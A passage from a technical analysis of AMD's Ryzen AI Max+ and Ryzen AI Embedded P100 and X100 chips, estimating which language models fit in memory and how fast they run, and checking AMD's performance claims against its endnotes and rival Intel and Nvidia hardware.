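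A bigger problem with the sum is that "4-bit" files usually take up more than 4 bits per parameter, because they also contain scaling factors that turn the rounded numbers back into approximate originals, and they often keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In a guide to running models on the Max+ 395, AMD lists a 4-bit file of 20.5 GB for a model with 35 billion parameters and one of 76 GB for a model with 122 billion, which is 4.7 and 5.0 bits per parameter. OpenAI's compact format uses 4.25 bits per parameter for most of GPT-OSS.

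The table applies these rates to a model with 200 billion parameters. The Linux column uses a limit of 105.5 GiB, which Geerling made available to the GPU on a Max+ 395 in *Increasing the VRAM allocation on AMD AI APUs under Linux*. The driver reports this limit as 108,000 MB.

| Bits per parameter | Size in GB | Size in GiB | Windows, 96 GiB | Linux, 105.5 GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 100 | 93.1 | Fits, 2.9 GiB left | Fits, 12.4 GiB left |
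| 4.25 | 106 | 99.0 | Too big | Fits, 6.5 GiB left |
| 4.7 | 118 | 109.4 | Too big | Too big |
| 5.0 | 125 | 116.4 | Too big | Too big |

On Windows, then, a model with 200 billion parameters fits on the GPU only in a format of almost exactly 4 bits per parameter, with a short context. Linux can let the GPU use more memory. According to AMD's Linux documentation, the default limit is about half the memory, and the user can raise it with a command and a restart. AMD's example sets the limit to "100 GB", which the tool converts to 26,214,400 pages. At the usual 4 KiB per page, that is exactly 100 GiB, so AMD's tool also labels GiB as GB.

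The same documentation advises against permanently reserving a large block for the GPU, because all the memory is equally fast and other programs can't use a reserved block even when no model is running. A higher limit lets the GPU use memory when needed and release it afterward. The limit can go beyond Geerling's 105.5 GiB, but AMD's example machine has only 125.65 GiB in total. A 200-billion-parameter model at 4.7 bits per parameter would leave about 16 GiB for the operating system, the key-value cache and all other programs.

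A model that exceeds the GPU's share of memory may still run, with the CPU handling the rest, but slowly. When AMD ran the 76 GB model on a machine that gave the GPU 64 GB, the CPU ran 39 percent of the model and generation dropped to 8.6 tokens per second, about a fifth of what the memory bandwidth would allow if everything ran on the GPU.

### 128 billion or 200 billion?

AMD published two different limits on model size on 5 January 2026. In its keynote release, AMD said the Max+ 392 and 388 support models of up to 128 billion parameters with 128 GB of memory. In its PC release, it gave a limit of 200 billion parameters for the Halo. The Halo's Max+ 395 has more CPU cores than the other two chips, but the same maximum memory and number of GPU units, so the hardware does not explain the gap.

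The lower number goes back to a Windows driver from the summer of 2025. According to AMD's notes, the driver raised the supported model size from 70 billion to 128 billion parameters in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models. AMD's *How To Run OpenAI’s GPT-OSS 20B and 120B Models* (2025) repeats the 128 billion figure and says that GPT-OSS 120B needs roughly 61 GB of the 96 GB available to the GPU. A model with 128 billion parameters in a typical 4-bit file takes 70 to 75 GiB, which leaves more than 20 GiB of that memory for a long conversation.

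The 200 billion figure seems to come from the simple 4-bit calculation. AMD states in an endnote that 200 billion parameters "require 128GB of unified memory", and it names GPT-OSS 120B but no model with 200 billion. In May, AMD (2026) repeated the claim and added a claim of 300 billion parameters for a successor with more memory. According to a footnote, the newer claim is based on 160 GB of graphics memory and 4-bit parameters, 300 billion of which take up 150 GB. The 200 billion claim is also made, at 4 bits, for Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has 128 GB too.

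The two limits are therefore compatible, but 128 billion is a better guide for someone who uses Windows or works with long documents. Neither limit indicates how fast a model will run.

### The ceiling on token generation

The Halo's memory can supply 256 GB each second, which sets a ceiling on generation speed:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

The calculation makes several assumptions:

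- The memory delivers its full theoretical bandwidth, and no other program is using it.
- The whole model is in the GPU's share of memory.
- The GPU reads each active parameter once per token and reads nothing else, so the key-value cache counts as zero.
- The computer serves one conversation and produces one token each time it goes through the model.

A dense model with 27 billion parameters takes up 16 to 17 GB at the 4.7 to 5 bits per parameter of AMD's actual files, which limits it to 15 to 16 tokens per second at most. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 13.5 GB and the limit would be 19 tokens per second, but the lower range is the one to use because it is based on the files people download.

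Even at full memory bandwidth, a dense model with 200 billion parameters at 4 bits would generate only 2.6 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take more than three minutes. A model of this size, the largest AMD advertises, is practical for conversation only if it is a mixture of experts.

GPT-OSS 120B has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.13 billion per token. Its file is 65.3 GB, an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter. At that average, the active parameters take up 2.9 GB and the ceiling on speed is about 90 tokens per second, nearly six times that of the much smaller dense model.

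That estimate is too generous, because the parameters used for each token take up more bits on average than those in the file as a whole. OpenAI compressed only the experts, which are sub-networks that are not all used for every token. The model uses 4 of its 128 experts in each layer, or about 3.6 billion expert parameters per token. The remaining 1.5 billion belong to parts that it always uses, which OpenAI's file stores at 16 bits. They make up less than 2 percent of the parameters in the file, but 30 percent of the parameters and more than half of the bytes read for each token.

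| GPT-OSS 120B: precision of the parts used for every token | Data read per token | Generation ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| About 4.5 bits, the average for the file | 2.9 GB | 89 tokens/s |
| 8 bits | 3.4 GB | 74 tokens/s |
| 16 bits, as OpenAI published them | 5.0 GB | 51 tokens/s |

Addison measured 56 tokens per second on the Halo, so the file in that test probably stored some of these parts in fewer than 16 bits. In the same test, Addison measured 13 tokens per second for a dense 27-billion-parameter model.

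Real speeds fall below the ceiling partly because memory never quite reaches its theoretical bandwidth. *Hardware specs*, an unofficial page from whylucian, lists about 215 GB/s measured on Strix Halo, 84 percent of the maximum. The source is weak but the figure is plausible, and that bandwidth would lower the range for the dense model to about 13 tokens per second.

Long conversations lower the speed further, because the GPU reads the key-value cache as well as the parameters. With OpenAI's original GPT-OSS file and a full context of 131,072 tokens, the GPU reads 9.8 GB for each new token instead of 5.0 GB, and the upper limit on speed drops from 51 to 26 tokens per second.

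Some software can exceed this ceiling with multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. AMD used this method in tests of Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer dense model. A model of that size could therefore run faster than 16 tokens per second, depending on how many predictions are correct. AMD recommends about 24 GB of graphics memory for Qwen 3.8 27B, compared with the 16 to 17 GB of a typical 4-bit file.

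### The ceiling on prompt processing

The limit here is the GPU's arithmetic, which AMD rates at up to 60 TFLOPS for the Halo, meaning 60 trillion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) per second. AMD's release does not give the precision, but 16-bit arithmetic fits. The whylucian page reaches nearly the same total from 512 operations per GPU unit per clock cycle:

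512 × 40 units × 2.9 billion cycles per second = 59.4 TFLOPS

Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The ceiling is:

Tokens per second = operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

The dense model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 billion operations per token, so the GPU can process at most about 1,100 tokens per second. With a 10,000-token document, roughly the length of a long magazine article, the user would wait at least nine seconds for the answer to begin. For GPT-OSS 120B, the same formula gives a limit of about 5,800 tokens per second, which reduces the minimum wait to less than two seconds.

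Both figures assume that the GPU runs at its top clock speed with every arithmetic circuit busy, and that multiplying by the parameters is the only work. *HeteroMosaic* (Jun, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by AMD engineers, cites earlier tests in which well-optimised code on AMD GPUs reached about 70 percent of the rated speed. That would lower the two figures to around 780 and 4,100 tokens per second. It also shows that other work grows with prompt length. In an 8-billion-parameter model, operations outside the large multiplications took up to 35 percent of the time with a 16,384-token prompt.

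The time needed to read weights from memory also limits how fast mixture-of-experts models process prompts. Programs such as llama.cpp split long prompts into pieces to save memory. A 512-token piece uses nearly every expert in GPT-OSS 120B, so the GPU must read the whole 65 GB file for each piece. That takes a quarter of a second, which caps the speed at about 2,000 tokens per second. Arithmetic would become the tighter limit only if the pieces were longer than about 1,500 tokens. Addison measured prompt speeds of 274 tokens per second for the dense model and 809 for GPT-OSS, well below all of these limits.

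### Why the two stages have different limits

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, explains that during generation the GPU uses each parameter only once per fetch from memory, which leaves arithmetic units idle. During prompt processing, the GPU can apply each fetched parameter to hundreds of tokens.

Engineers compare the two cases with a measure called arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads. The dense 27-billion-parameter model does 54 billion operations for every 16 GB during generation, or 3.4 per byte. The hardware has a corresponding figure, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls machine balance: peak operations per second divided by bandwidth. For the Halo it is:

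60 trillion ÷ 256 billion = 234 operations per byte

Memory limits a program's speed when its intensity is below 234, and arithmetic does above that. Generation has an intensity of 3.4, so it uses less than 2 percent of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. Processing 70 tokens together raises the intensity to about 236, so arithmetic limits how fast this model can process any prompt longer than a short paragraph.

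The NPU cannot raise the limit on generation speed, because it reads from the same memory. It could speed up prompt processing, but only slightly, because the chip's GPU is so large. Jun and colleagues calculated that, under ideal conditions, using the GPU and NPU together could make the Max+ 395 at most about 1.25 times as fast as its GPU alone.

### What the calculations predict for rival machines

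Nvidia's DGX Spark is a good test of this reasoning. Its bandwidth is 273 GB/s according to Nvidia's specifications, only 7 percent more than the Halo's. It should therefore generate only about one more token per second with the dense 27-billion-parameter model.

Prompt processing is harder to predict, because the Spark's advertised speed is for a different kind of arithmetic from the Halo's. Nvidia's rating of 1 PFLOP, or 1,000 TFLOPS, is 17 times the Halo's figure, but it is a theoretical rate for 4-bit numbers using sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero in specially prepared models, according to a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2025). Sparsity normally doubles the rating, so an ordinary model would get about 500 TFLOPS at 4 bits, roughly eight times the Halo's figure. The whylucian page lists only 62.5 TFLOPS for the Spark at 16 bits, which would make the two machines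 practically equal.

Peddie notes that AMD's GPU has no equivalent of the Spark's 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. On the Halo, a 4-bit model file saves memory and speeds up generation, but the GPU has to convert the parameters to a larger format before multiplying. The Spark should therefore process prompts clearly faster, by up to about eight times, whenever its software uses low-precision arithmetic. In Addison's results, as predicted, the two machines generate text at nearly the same speed and the Spark processes prompts much faster.

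*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) lists Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip at about 65 TFLOPS at 16 bits, close to the Halo, and 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than three times the Halo's. The Mac should take about as long as the Halo to process a prompt but write the answer three times as fast, at up to about 50 tokens per second for the dense model. Apple now sells it with at most 96 GB of memory, having withdrawn the larger versions during the 2026 memory shortage, so the Halo can hold larger models.

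## Ryzen AI Embedded: chips for cars, factories and robots

AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded chips, which go into products such as car dashboards, ultrasound scanners and robots, use the same silicon as its PC chips. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Announces Zen 5-based Ryzen AI Embedded P100 Family of Chips* (2026), the P100 series uses the laptop designs Krackan Point and Strix Point, and the X100 series uses Strix Halo, the large design in the Ryzen AI Max+ chips. The article describes reliability and support as the main differences from the PC chips.

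### What makes a chip "embedded"

The package is the least distinctive part of these chips. Each has solder balls on its underside, which the manufacturer melts onto a circuit board, so there is no socket to work loose in a vibrating machine. AMD's laptop chips are also soldered, and the P100 shares their 25 by 40 mm package.

AMD (2026) specifies a temperature range of 0 to 105°C for the standard P100 models and −40 to 105°C for the industrial and automotive ones. These are junction temperatures, meaning the temperature of the silicon itself, so the air around a busy chip has to be well below 105°C. The −40°C limit lets a car start after a severe frost.

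Manufacturers also need a chip to keep running and to stay on sale. AMD's product brief for the X100 lists a standard reliability period of 2.5 years, with an extended option of up to 10 years. AMD also promises to produce the chip for 10 years. Without that production commitment, the maker of a surgical robot might have to redesign its circuit board and retest the whole machine after a few years.

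The last requirement is a predictable response time, which engineers call determinism. A robot arm that corrects its position 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for each correction. A chip that averages 0.5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 3 is worse for this job than one that always takes 0.9 milliseconds. AMD offers special firmware and a real-time version of Linux for the X100 to limit such delays.

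### The P100 models

ServeTheHome describes the six January models as essentially two chips in several grades:

| Model | Grade | CPU cores | Top CPU clock | GPU compute units | NPU rating | Power range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P121 | Commercial | 4 | 4.4 GHz | 2 | 30 TOPS | 15–54 W |
| P132 | Commercial | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 4 | 50 TOPS | 15–54 W |
| P121i | Industrial | 4 | 4.4 GHz | 2 | 30 TOPS | 15–54 W |
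| P132i | Industrial | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 4 | 50 TOPS | 15–54 W |
| P122a | Automotive | 4 | 3.65 GHz | 4 | 30 TOPS | 15–30 W |
| P132a | Automotive | 6 | 3.65 GHz | 4 | 50 TOPS | 25–45 W |

The car versions have the lowest clock speeds and no USB4, but they have extra features for detecting and handling memory errors. They also meet AEC-Q100, the car industry's stress-test standard for chips.

All six models have two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports with time-sensitive networking, which delivers messages on a fixed schedule. AMD's laptop chips have no such ports, and ServeTheHome wondered whether the laptop silicon had contained them all along. If so, they are probably only in Krackan Point, because AMD lists none for the larger P100 models it added in March. CNX Software (2026) gives these figures for the additions:

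| Model | CPU cores | Top CPU clock | L3 cache | GPU compute units | NPU rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P164 and P164i | 8 | 5.0 GHz | 16 MB | 12 | 50 TOPS |
| P174 and P174i | 10 | 5.0 GHz | 24 MB | 12 | 50 TOPS |
| P185 and P185i | 12 | 5.1 GHz | 24 MB | 16 | 50 TOPS |

The industrial versions, marked "i", support slower memory (8000 MT/s instead of 8533). There are no car versions of these chips. The P185 has the same core count, top CPU clock and GPU as the HX 375 laptop chip from the 300 series, but its NPU is rated 5 TOPS lower.

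### Why the same chips have 50 TOPS and 80 TOPS

AMD (2026) advertises the March models with "up to 80 system TOPS". That figure covers the whole chip, and the NPU still accounts for only 50. The GPU can supply most of the rest, if it handles 8-bit numbers at the same rate as 16-bit ones:

512 operations × 16 units × 2.9 billion cycles per second = 23.8 TOPS

The remaining 6 or so would come from the CPU cores. AMD says the new chips have 36 percent more system TOPS than the earlier P100 models, which implies about 59 for the older ones. The best NPU in those older chips was already rated at 50, so the whole increase comes from the larger GPU and CPU. An object detector that runs on the NPU doesn't benefit from it. To approach 80 TOPS, a machine would need suitable work for all three processors at once, and they share memory and a power supply.

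AMD's claim of "up to 8x" more GPU computing power matches the ratio between the P185's 16 GPU units and the P121's two. The P132, the better of the January chips, has four, so the increase over that chip is about fourfold.

### One use: a car's digital cockpit

A digital cockpit replaces a car's separate instruments, radio and navigation unit with a few screens and one computer. The speedometer has to keep working even if a passenger's video app crashes. AMD's software isolates them from each other with Xen, an open-source hypervisor. A hypervisor is software that divides one computer among several operating systems, giving each its own memory and a share of processor time.

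A driver's spoken request for a charging station might go through the system like this:

1. When the car starts, Xen launches the operating systems. In AMD's example, a version of Linux runs the dashboard, FreeRTOS (a small real-time system) handles control tasks, and Android or Windows runs apps.
2. The microphones pick up the request, and a speech model on the NPU turns it into text. The NPU can also run camera models that recognise gestures.
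3. The text goes to the navigation app in Android through a channel that the car's designers have set up between the two systems.
4. The GPU draws the map on the central screen and the speed on the instrument screen. It can supply up to four 4K displays at 120 frames per second.
5. If the navigation app brings Android down, Xen can restart Android while Linux continues to show the speed.

AMD calls the design "ASIL-B capable". ASIL B is the second-lowest of four levels in the car industry's safety standard, and the carmaker still has to show that its finished system meets that level.

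Xen separates the operating systems, but they still compete for memory bandwidth. At 4 bytes per pixel, refreshing one 4K screen 120 times a second takes 4 GB/s, so four screens take 16 GB/s before the GPU draws anything new. The P132a's memory supplies about 120 GB/s, assuming it has the same 16-byte connection as the laptop chips. A language model for the voice assistant would share the rest with the graphics and every other program.

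Epic Games showed a working cockpit of this kind at CES. Rozek's *Driving the future* describes it as built with Epic's Unreal Engine 5 and running entirely on a P100. DSP Concepts is also working with AMD to bring its car audio software to the automotive models (AMD, 2026).

### The X100 models

AMD's product brief lists three sizes of X100:

| Model | CPU cores | Top CPU clock | L3 cache | GPU compute units | NPU rating |
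|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X168 | 8 | 5.0 GHz | 32 MB | 32 | 50 TOPS |
| X188 | 12 | 5.0 GHz | 64 MB | 32 | 50 TOPS |
| X199 | 16 | 5.1 GHz | 64 MB | 40 | 50 TOPS |

Each also comes in an industrial version for temperatures down to −40°C. The brief lists only 32 MB of cache for the X188i, which is probably a misprint, because its twelve cores need two CPU chiplets with 32 MB each. All the models have a nominal power of 55 watts and a range of 45 to 120 watts.

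They take up to 128 GB of memory at 8533 MT/s, which gives them 273 GB/s of bandwidth. That is 7 percent more than the Max+ 395 has, and it raises the ceiling on token generation by the same percentage. AMD repeats its claim about models with 200 billion parameters, but such models have the same problems with fit and speed as on the Halo.

### AMD's case for the X100 in robots

AMD's *From Benchmarks to Behavior* (2026) points out that a robot must work out where it is, detect obstacles, plan a path and adjust its motors all at the same time. The motor adjustments run in a control loop, in which the computer repeatedly reads the sensors, calculates a correction and sends it to the motors. Much of this work is decision logic that cannot simply move to a GPU. A robot with a fast GPU and an overloaded CPU may therefore recognise an obstacle in time but steer too late. AMD argues that robot makers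 should look for spare CPU capacity as well as AI speed, and that a chip with 16 strong CPU cores saves them from adding a second processor.

AMD commissioned Open Navigation, a robot-navigation company, to test this argument. Macenski, in *[Nav2] Open Navigation's Robotics Workload Benchmark Release*, describes the task as an autonomous forklift picking up and placing loads in a 180,000-square-foot warehouse. The computer processes nine streams of sensor data and steers the forklift while a vision-language model with 31 billion parameters looks for hazards. The forklift can't stop to wait for the model's output.

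The comparison was with Jetson Thor, the newest computer in Nvidia's Jetson line of robot modules. AMD reports "up to 3.4x better real-time reliability" over ten missions, based on how often each machine missed a control-loop deadline. It also reports up to 1.6 times as much spare computing capacity.

The result is plausible, because Thor has 14 Arm cores with one thread each, while the AMD chip has 16 cores with two threads each. However, the test used a GMKtec mini-PC with a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 instead of an X100, and the chip was set to 120 watts, more than twice the X100's nominal power. A battery-powered robot may not be able to supply that much power, and the advantage could shrink at 55 watts. AMD's article also doesn't give the number of missed deadlines, and missing 3.4 times as many matters far less if both machines rarely miss any. The benchmark is open source, so robot makers can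 repeat it at their own power settings.

Kria AI is a ready-made robot computer module that carries an X100. AMD (2026) says it can make more than 8,000 control decisions a second while a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, responds in under 100 milliseconds. In the endnote, AMD attributes the first figure to a Bosch Rexroth controller running on an X100, and the second to a separate benchmark by the company embedL. It does not say there that the two ran together.

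### What the endnotes say about AMD's performance claims

Most of AMD's figures for these chips are estimates, or come from a PC chip with its settings changed to match the X199:

| AMD's claim | Compared with | Basis in the endnote |
|---|---|---|
| P100: 35% faster graphics | Ryzen Embedded V2A46 | AMD test of a P132a on its own board, which AMD calls an estimate |
| P100: up to 2.2× CPU speed | Ryzen Embedded V2A46 | Estimate |
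| P100: up to 3× AI performance | Ryzen Embedded 8000 | One NPU rating divided by the other |
| X100: up to 2.1× CPU speed, 1.7× graphics | Intel Core Ultra X7 358H | Max+ 395 at 45 W; Intel result projected from 30 W |
| X100: 3.5× token generation, 1.4× faster first token | Intel Core Ultra X7 358H | Max+ 395 at 45 W; Intel laptop in performance mode |
| X100: 1.3× speed on robot AI models | Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | Projection from a Max+ 395 at 55 W; Orin at 60 W |
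| X100: up to 2.3× as many AI agents | Nvidia Jetson T5000 (Thor) | Calculation by the company mimik, which AMD commissioned |
| X100: 1.7× ultrasound processing | Desktop PC with an Nvidia graphics card | Max+ PRO 395 |

AMD overstates the P100's single-thread CPU performance. It claims up to 2.2 times the speed in both single-thread and multi-thread work, but the figures in its endnote are 1.84 times for single-thread work and 2.25 times for multi-thread.

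AMD based its claim that the P100 has "up to 3X higher AI inference performance" on dividing 50 TOPS by the older rating of 16, not on a measurement. The same calculation gives less than a twofold increase for the 30 TOPS models. AMD itself calls peak TOPS "a theoretical marketing metric" on its X100 web page, *Built For What You Do Next*.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD's new X100 chip lineup puts embedded Ryzen AI 'Strix Halo' chips* advises taking AMD's Intel comparisons with "a massive dash of salt." AMD ran its own chip at 45 watts on a development board and Intel's in an MSI laptop with a 30-watt limit. For the CPU and graphics tests, AMD used public benchmark data to estimate how Intel's chip would perform at 45 watts.

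The token generation result also looks too high given the two machines' memory bandwidth, which usually limits generation speed. Intel's chip has a 128-bit memory connection, which supplies about 137 GB/s at the memory speed AMD tested. The AMD machine had 256 GB/s, or 1.9 times as much. A lead of 3.5 times suggests that something else held the Intel laptop back, perhaps its power limit or its graphics software.

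The ultrasound test better illustrates what shared memory can do. AMD timed the whole job, from copying the raw signal to showing the picture, so the result includes the time spent moving data to the separate graphics card. AMD's announcement calls the rival card an RTX 4000 Ada, but the endnote identifies it as the small-form-factor version.

Outside analysis of the P100 adds little information about its speed. The public summary of TechInsights' *AMD Pushes Ryzen AI Embedded P100 for Edge AI and Automotive Compute* (2026) repeats AMD's 35 percent figure for graphics and includes no new measurements. Independent tests of Max+ 395 computers are useful indirect evidence of the X100's speed if the robot using it has similar power and cooling.

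### How the X100 compares with Nvidia's Jetson and Intel's chips

The X199 and Jetson Thor have nearly identical memory, so their maximum token generation speed should be about the same. The Robot Report lists Thor with 128 GB at about 273 GB/s and a power range of 40 to 130 watts.

Thor can do AI arithmetic much faster than the X199. Nvidia rates Thor at 2,070 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, while the X199's GPU reaches about 59 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate, so Thor's figure corresponds to about 520 TFLOPS at 16 bits, or 260 if Nvidia assumed sparsity as it did for the DGX Spark. Even 260 is more than four times AMD's figure, so Thor should be clearly faster at processing camera images and long prompts. That may be why AMD compared its chip's speed on robot AI models with that of Orin, Thor's predecessor.

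AMD claims up to three times the peak rate of Nvidia's Thor in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which radar and ultrasound use. It also offers up to ten years of continuous operation, compared with the five it says Nvidia specifies.

AMD's comparison of operating temperatures is less fair. AMD lists −40 to 105°C for the X100 and −25 to 80°C for Thor, but the X100's range is for the silicon, while Thor's is for the metal plate on the outside of Nvidia's module. The silicon under that plate is hotter, so the two upper limits are closer than the figures suggest.

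Intel's Core Ultra Series 3, which Intel also sells for robots, is closer to AMD's design because it combines an x86 CPU, a GPU and an NPU in one package. The X7 358H has 16 CPU cores, but Tom's Hardware notes that the X100 has much more silicon. The X100 should win a graphics test. A robot maker would also want to know the price of each chip and how it performs at the power its robot can supply.

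Nvidia has an advantage in robotics software. The Next Web's *AMD teams up with Eric Trump-backed Foundation to build humanoid robots* (2026) notes that many robotics start-ups already rely on Jetson and on Isaac, Nvidia's simulation software. AMD says its conversion tool preserves an average of 75 percent of code written for Nvidia GPUs, but it tested the tool on 15 sample programs totalling 1,199 lines, far less code than a real robot uses.

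### Named customers and board makers

The clearest customer for the X100 is Foundation, a San Francisco company that makes humanoid robots for factories and the US military. It designed its next robot, the Phantom MK-2, around AMD chips. Neither company disclosed how many chips the deal covers. The companies claim 2.5 times faster inference and 3 times faster training than Nvidia's products, but The Next Web found neither a published method nor the names of the Nvidia chips used in the comparison.

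Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC, open software* (2026) also lists ABB, Universal Robots and Rexroth among AMD's robotics collaborators. A collaborator isn't necessarily a customer, so these companies may not all sell robots with an X100.

AMD's January and March announcements name no carmaker for the P100, but AMD has experience in this market. It says ECARX, a supplier of car computers, built a cockpit system with the older Ryzen Embedded V2000 and separate Radeon graphics chips.

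Many manufacturers will buy these chips on a finished board. Advantech, congatec and Kontron have announced P100 products, and CNX Software mentions a small motherboard from Sapphire. AMD's launch partners for X100 modules are Arbor, congatec, iBase, IEI, Sapphire and Seavo. *IEI pairs NANO-X100 with Ryzen AI for edge AI inference* (Tu, 2026) reports that IEI showed the NANO-X100, a 4-inch single-board computer, at AMD's developer event in July.

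### Promised dates and what happened

| Product | Samples | Production date AMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| P100, 4–6 cores | With early customers by January 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| P100, 8–12 cores | Promised for the first quarter; under way by 9 March | July 2026 |
| X100 | Promised for the first half; began in June | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Kria AI modules with the X100 | Developer kit with early customers by July | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

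AMD met its sampling dates, although X100 sampling did not begin until the last month of the promised period. The production dates are harder to check because they are forecasts and AMD's later announcements do not confirm that the P100 shipped on time. The March announcement is confusing because AMD describes P100 products from Advantech, congatec and Kontron as "currently available", yet it puts production of the chips in the second quarter at the earliest, and Kontron itself describes what its board "will be" equipped with.

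Foundation planned to open a factory in October to build 5,000 robots a year. AMD expected to begin X100 production that same quarter, but as of 5 December there was still no confirmation that it had begun.

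## AMD's own tests of its PC chips and how they were set up

AMD attaches an endnote to nearly every performance figure it publishes, listing the computers, software and settings used. The endnotes often support a narrower claim than the headline makes, and one describes a different product from the one in the headline.

### Ryzen AI 400 against Intel's Core Ultra 9 288V

AMD's main laptop claims compare the 12-core Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 with Intel's Core Ultra 9 288V, an eight-core chip for thin laptops. These are the results in a slide deck from AMD (2026), which tested the chips in December 2025:

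| Claim | Average lead | Range | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking | 29% | 27–30% | Office programs during a ten-person Teams video call with background blur |
| Content creation | 71% | 5–116% | Six creative programs and benchmarks |
| Gaming | 12% | 5–19% | Seven games at 1080p and low settings |
| NPU speed | 5% | Average only | Six image-processing models |

In the first three tests, AMD ran its own chip in an ASUS Zenbook S16 and Intel's in an HP OmniBook Ultra Flip. Both laptops had 32 GB of memory and ran in Windows' "Best Performance" mode. AMD labels the chips as 28 and 30 watts, but the endnotes don't give the power the laptops drew. The ASUS is a 16-inch laptop and the HP is a 14-inch one, so the AMD chip probably had better cooling.

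The multitasking lead, which AMD rounds to 1.3 times, is similar in every Office program. In content creation, AMD's chip averaged 1.7 times the speed of Intel's, but its lead varied widely by program. It was 5 percent in the video editor DaVinci Resolve, 21 percent in Photoshop, and 83 to 116 percent in Cinebench, Handbrake, 7zip and Blender, where AMD's chip was about twice as fast on average. Those four programs can use every core, and AMD's chip runs 24 threads (separate streams of instructions) at once while Intel's runs eight. Someone who renders 3D scenes all day might see the full benefit, but a photographer would probably see a gain closer to the 21 percent measured in Photoshop than to the 71 percent average.

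The HX 470's NPU has a 15 percent higher TOPS rating than the Intel chip's, but it scored only 5 percent higher in the NPU test.

AMD also claims 1.7 times higher "unplugged productivity". For this test, AMD ran Cinebench, which renders a 3D image on all the cores, on battery power. The result shows the AMD chip keeps most of its lead when unplugged, but the test has little to do with writing documents or answering email.

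The largest speedups in the deck are 17 times for image creation, 5.5 times for app building and 2.3 times for document writing. The tests compared people working with and without AI, and none used a Ryzen AI 400 chip. In the image test, the laptop without AI was also an older model. AMD's sales sheet swaps the endnotes for image creation and app building. Any laptop with a cloud AI service would probably save much of the same time.

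### Why AMD chose the 288V

Intel announced the 288V's successor, Panther Lake, on the same day as Ryzen AI 400. Pre-orders for Panther Lake laptops began on 6 January (Intel, 2026), so AMD could not have bought one for its December tests. The 288V was a reasonable substitute because it has a similar power rating and is used in similar laptops.

The choice was still convenient for AMD. Intel was already selling the 16-core Core Ultra 9 285H and used it in its own comparisons. That chip normally uses more power, but it would probably have narrowed AMD's lead in programs that use every core. AMD's NPU chart lists Panther Lake at 50 TOPS, so AMD also knew that chip was coming.

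The choice matters most for games. AMD claims a 12 percent lead over the 288V, while Intel claims up to 77 percent for its new top chip over the same generation, according to PC Gamer's *AMD claims Intel's CES comparisons are 'not even a fair fight'*. Intel ran its new chip at 45 watts and the 288V at 25, so part of that gain comes from extra power. Even so, AMD's chart alone would have given buyers a poor idea of the competition arriving that month.

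AMD published a comparison with Panther Lake later in January. Mujtaba reports in *AMD Fires Back At Intel Panther Lake* that the comparison relied on AMD's expectations and Intel's published figures because the chips were not yet on sale. AMD compared Ryzen AI 400 with the Panther Lake models that have small GPUs. It compared the much bigger Ryzen AI Max+ 395 with Intel's largest GPU and claimed that the AMD chip's graphics were 37 percent faster. Tom's Guide's *Shots fired! AMD claims its Ryzen AI CPUs beat Intel Panther Lake* advises readers not to take these projections "as gospel".

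Intel chose which rival chips to compare against in much the same way. It compared its top Panther Lake chip with AMD's older HX 370, and AMD's Rahul Tikoo complained to Tom's Hardware that Intel had compared "their highest-end to our midpoint". Intel also claims in its *Performance Index* that its Core Ultra 9 386H is up to 10 percent faster than AMD's Ryzen AI 9 465 in the single-core version of Cinebench. AMD advertises results from the version that uses every core, so both companies' claims can be true.

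### "Multi-day battery life"

AMD measured 20 hours of video playback and 17 hours of web browsing on the HX 470. The 24-hour figure in the slide deck comes from one of the smaller chips, the 450 or 445, in a 14-inch Zenbook. AMD presumably uses "multi-day" to mean two eight-hour days of browsing, which 17 hours would cover.

Playing video and browsing the web are both light work. A dedicated circuit decodes video while most of the chip is idle, and the processor spends much of its time waiting while someone reads a web page. AMD also set the laptops to "Power Efficiency" mode for the battery tests, but used "Best Performance" for the speed tests against Intel. An owner cannot expect the advertised speed and battery life at the same time.

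The endnote doesn't give the battery's capacity or the screen's brightness, both of which can change the result by hours. AMD also doesn't compare battery life with the 288V in its deck, although it compares the two chips on almost everything else. The test therefore shows how long a Ryzen AI 400 laptop can last under favourable conditions, but not whether it lasts longer than an Intel one.

### Ryzen AI Max+: tokens per dollar

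At CES, AMD said that a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 computer delivers 1.5 times as many tokens per second per dollar as Nvidia's DGX Spark with GPT-OSS 20B, and 1.7 times as many with GPT-OSS 120B. This measure is generation speed divided by the computer's purchase price, and doesn't include electricity costs.

CRN Asia's *AMD refreshes Ryzen AI chips, goes after Nvidia’s DGX Spark* (2026) identifies the AMD machine as an HP Z2 Mini G1a, as does HotHardware's *AMD Goes All-In On AI At CES 2026* (2026). However, the endnote to a blog post by AMD (2026) lists a Framework Desktop at $2,566 and a DGX Spark at $4,000. The price difference alone gives AMD an advantage of:

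$4,000 ÷ $2,566 = 1.56

Dividing AMD's ratios by 1.56 gives the difference in speed:

| Model | Tokens per dollar, AMD ÷ Nvidia | Price advantage | Implied speed, AMD ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.5 | 1.56 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.7 | 1.56 | 1.09 |

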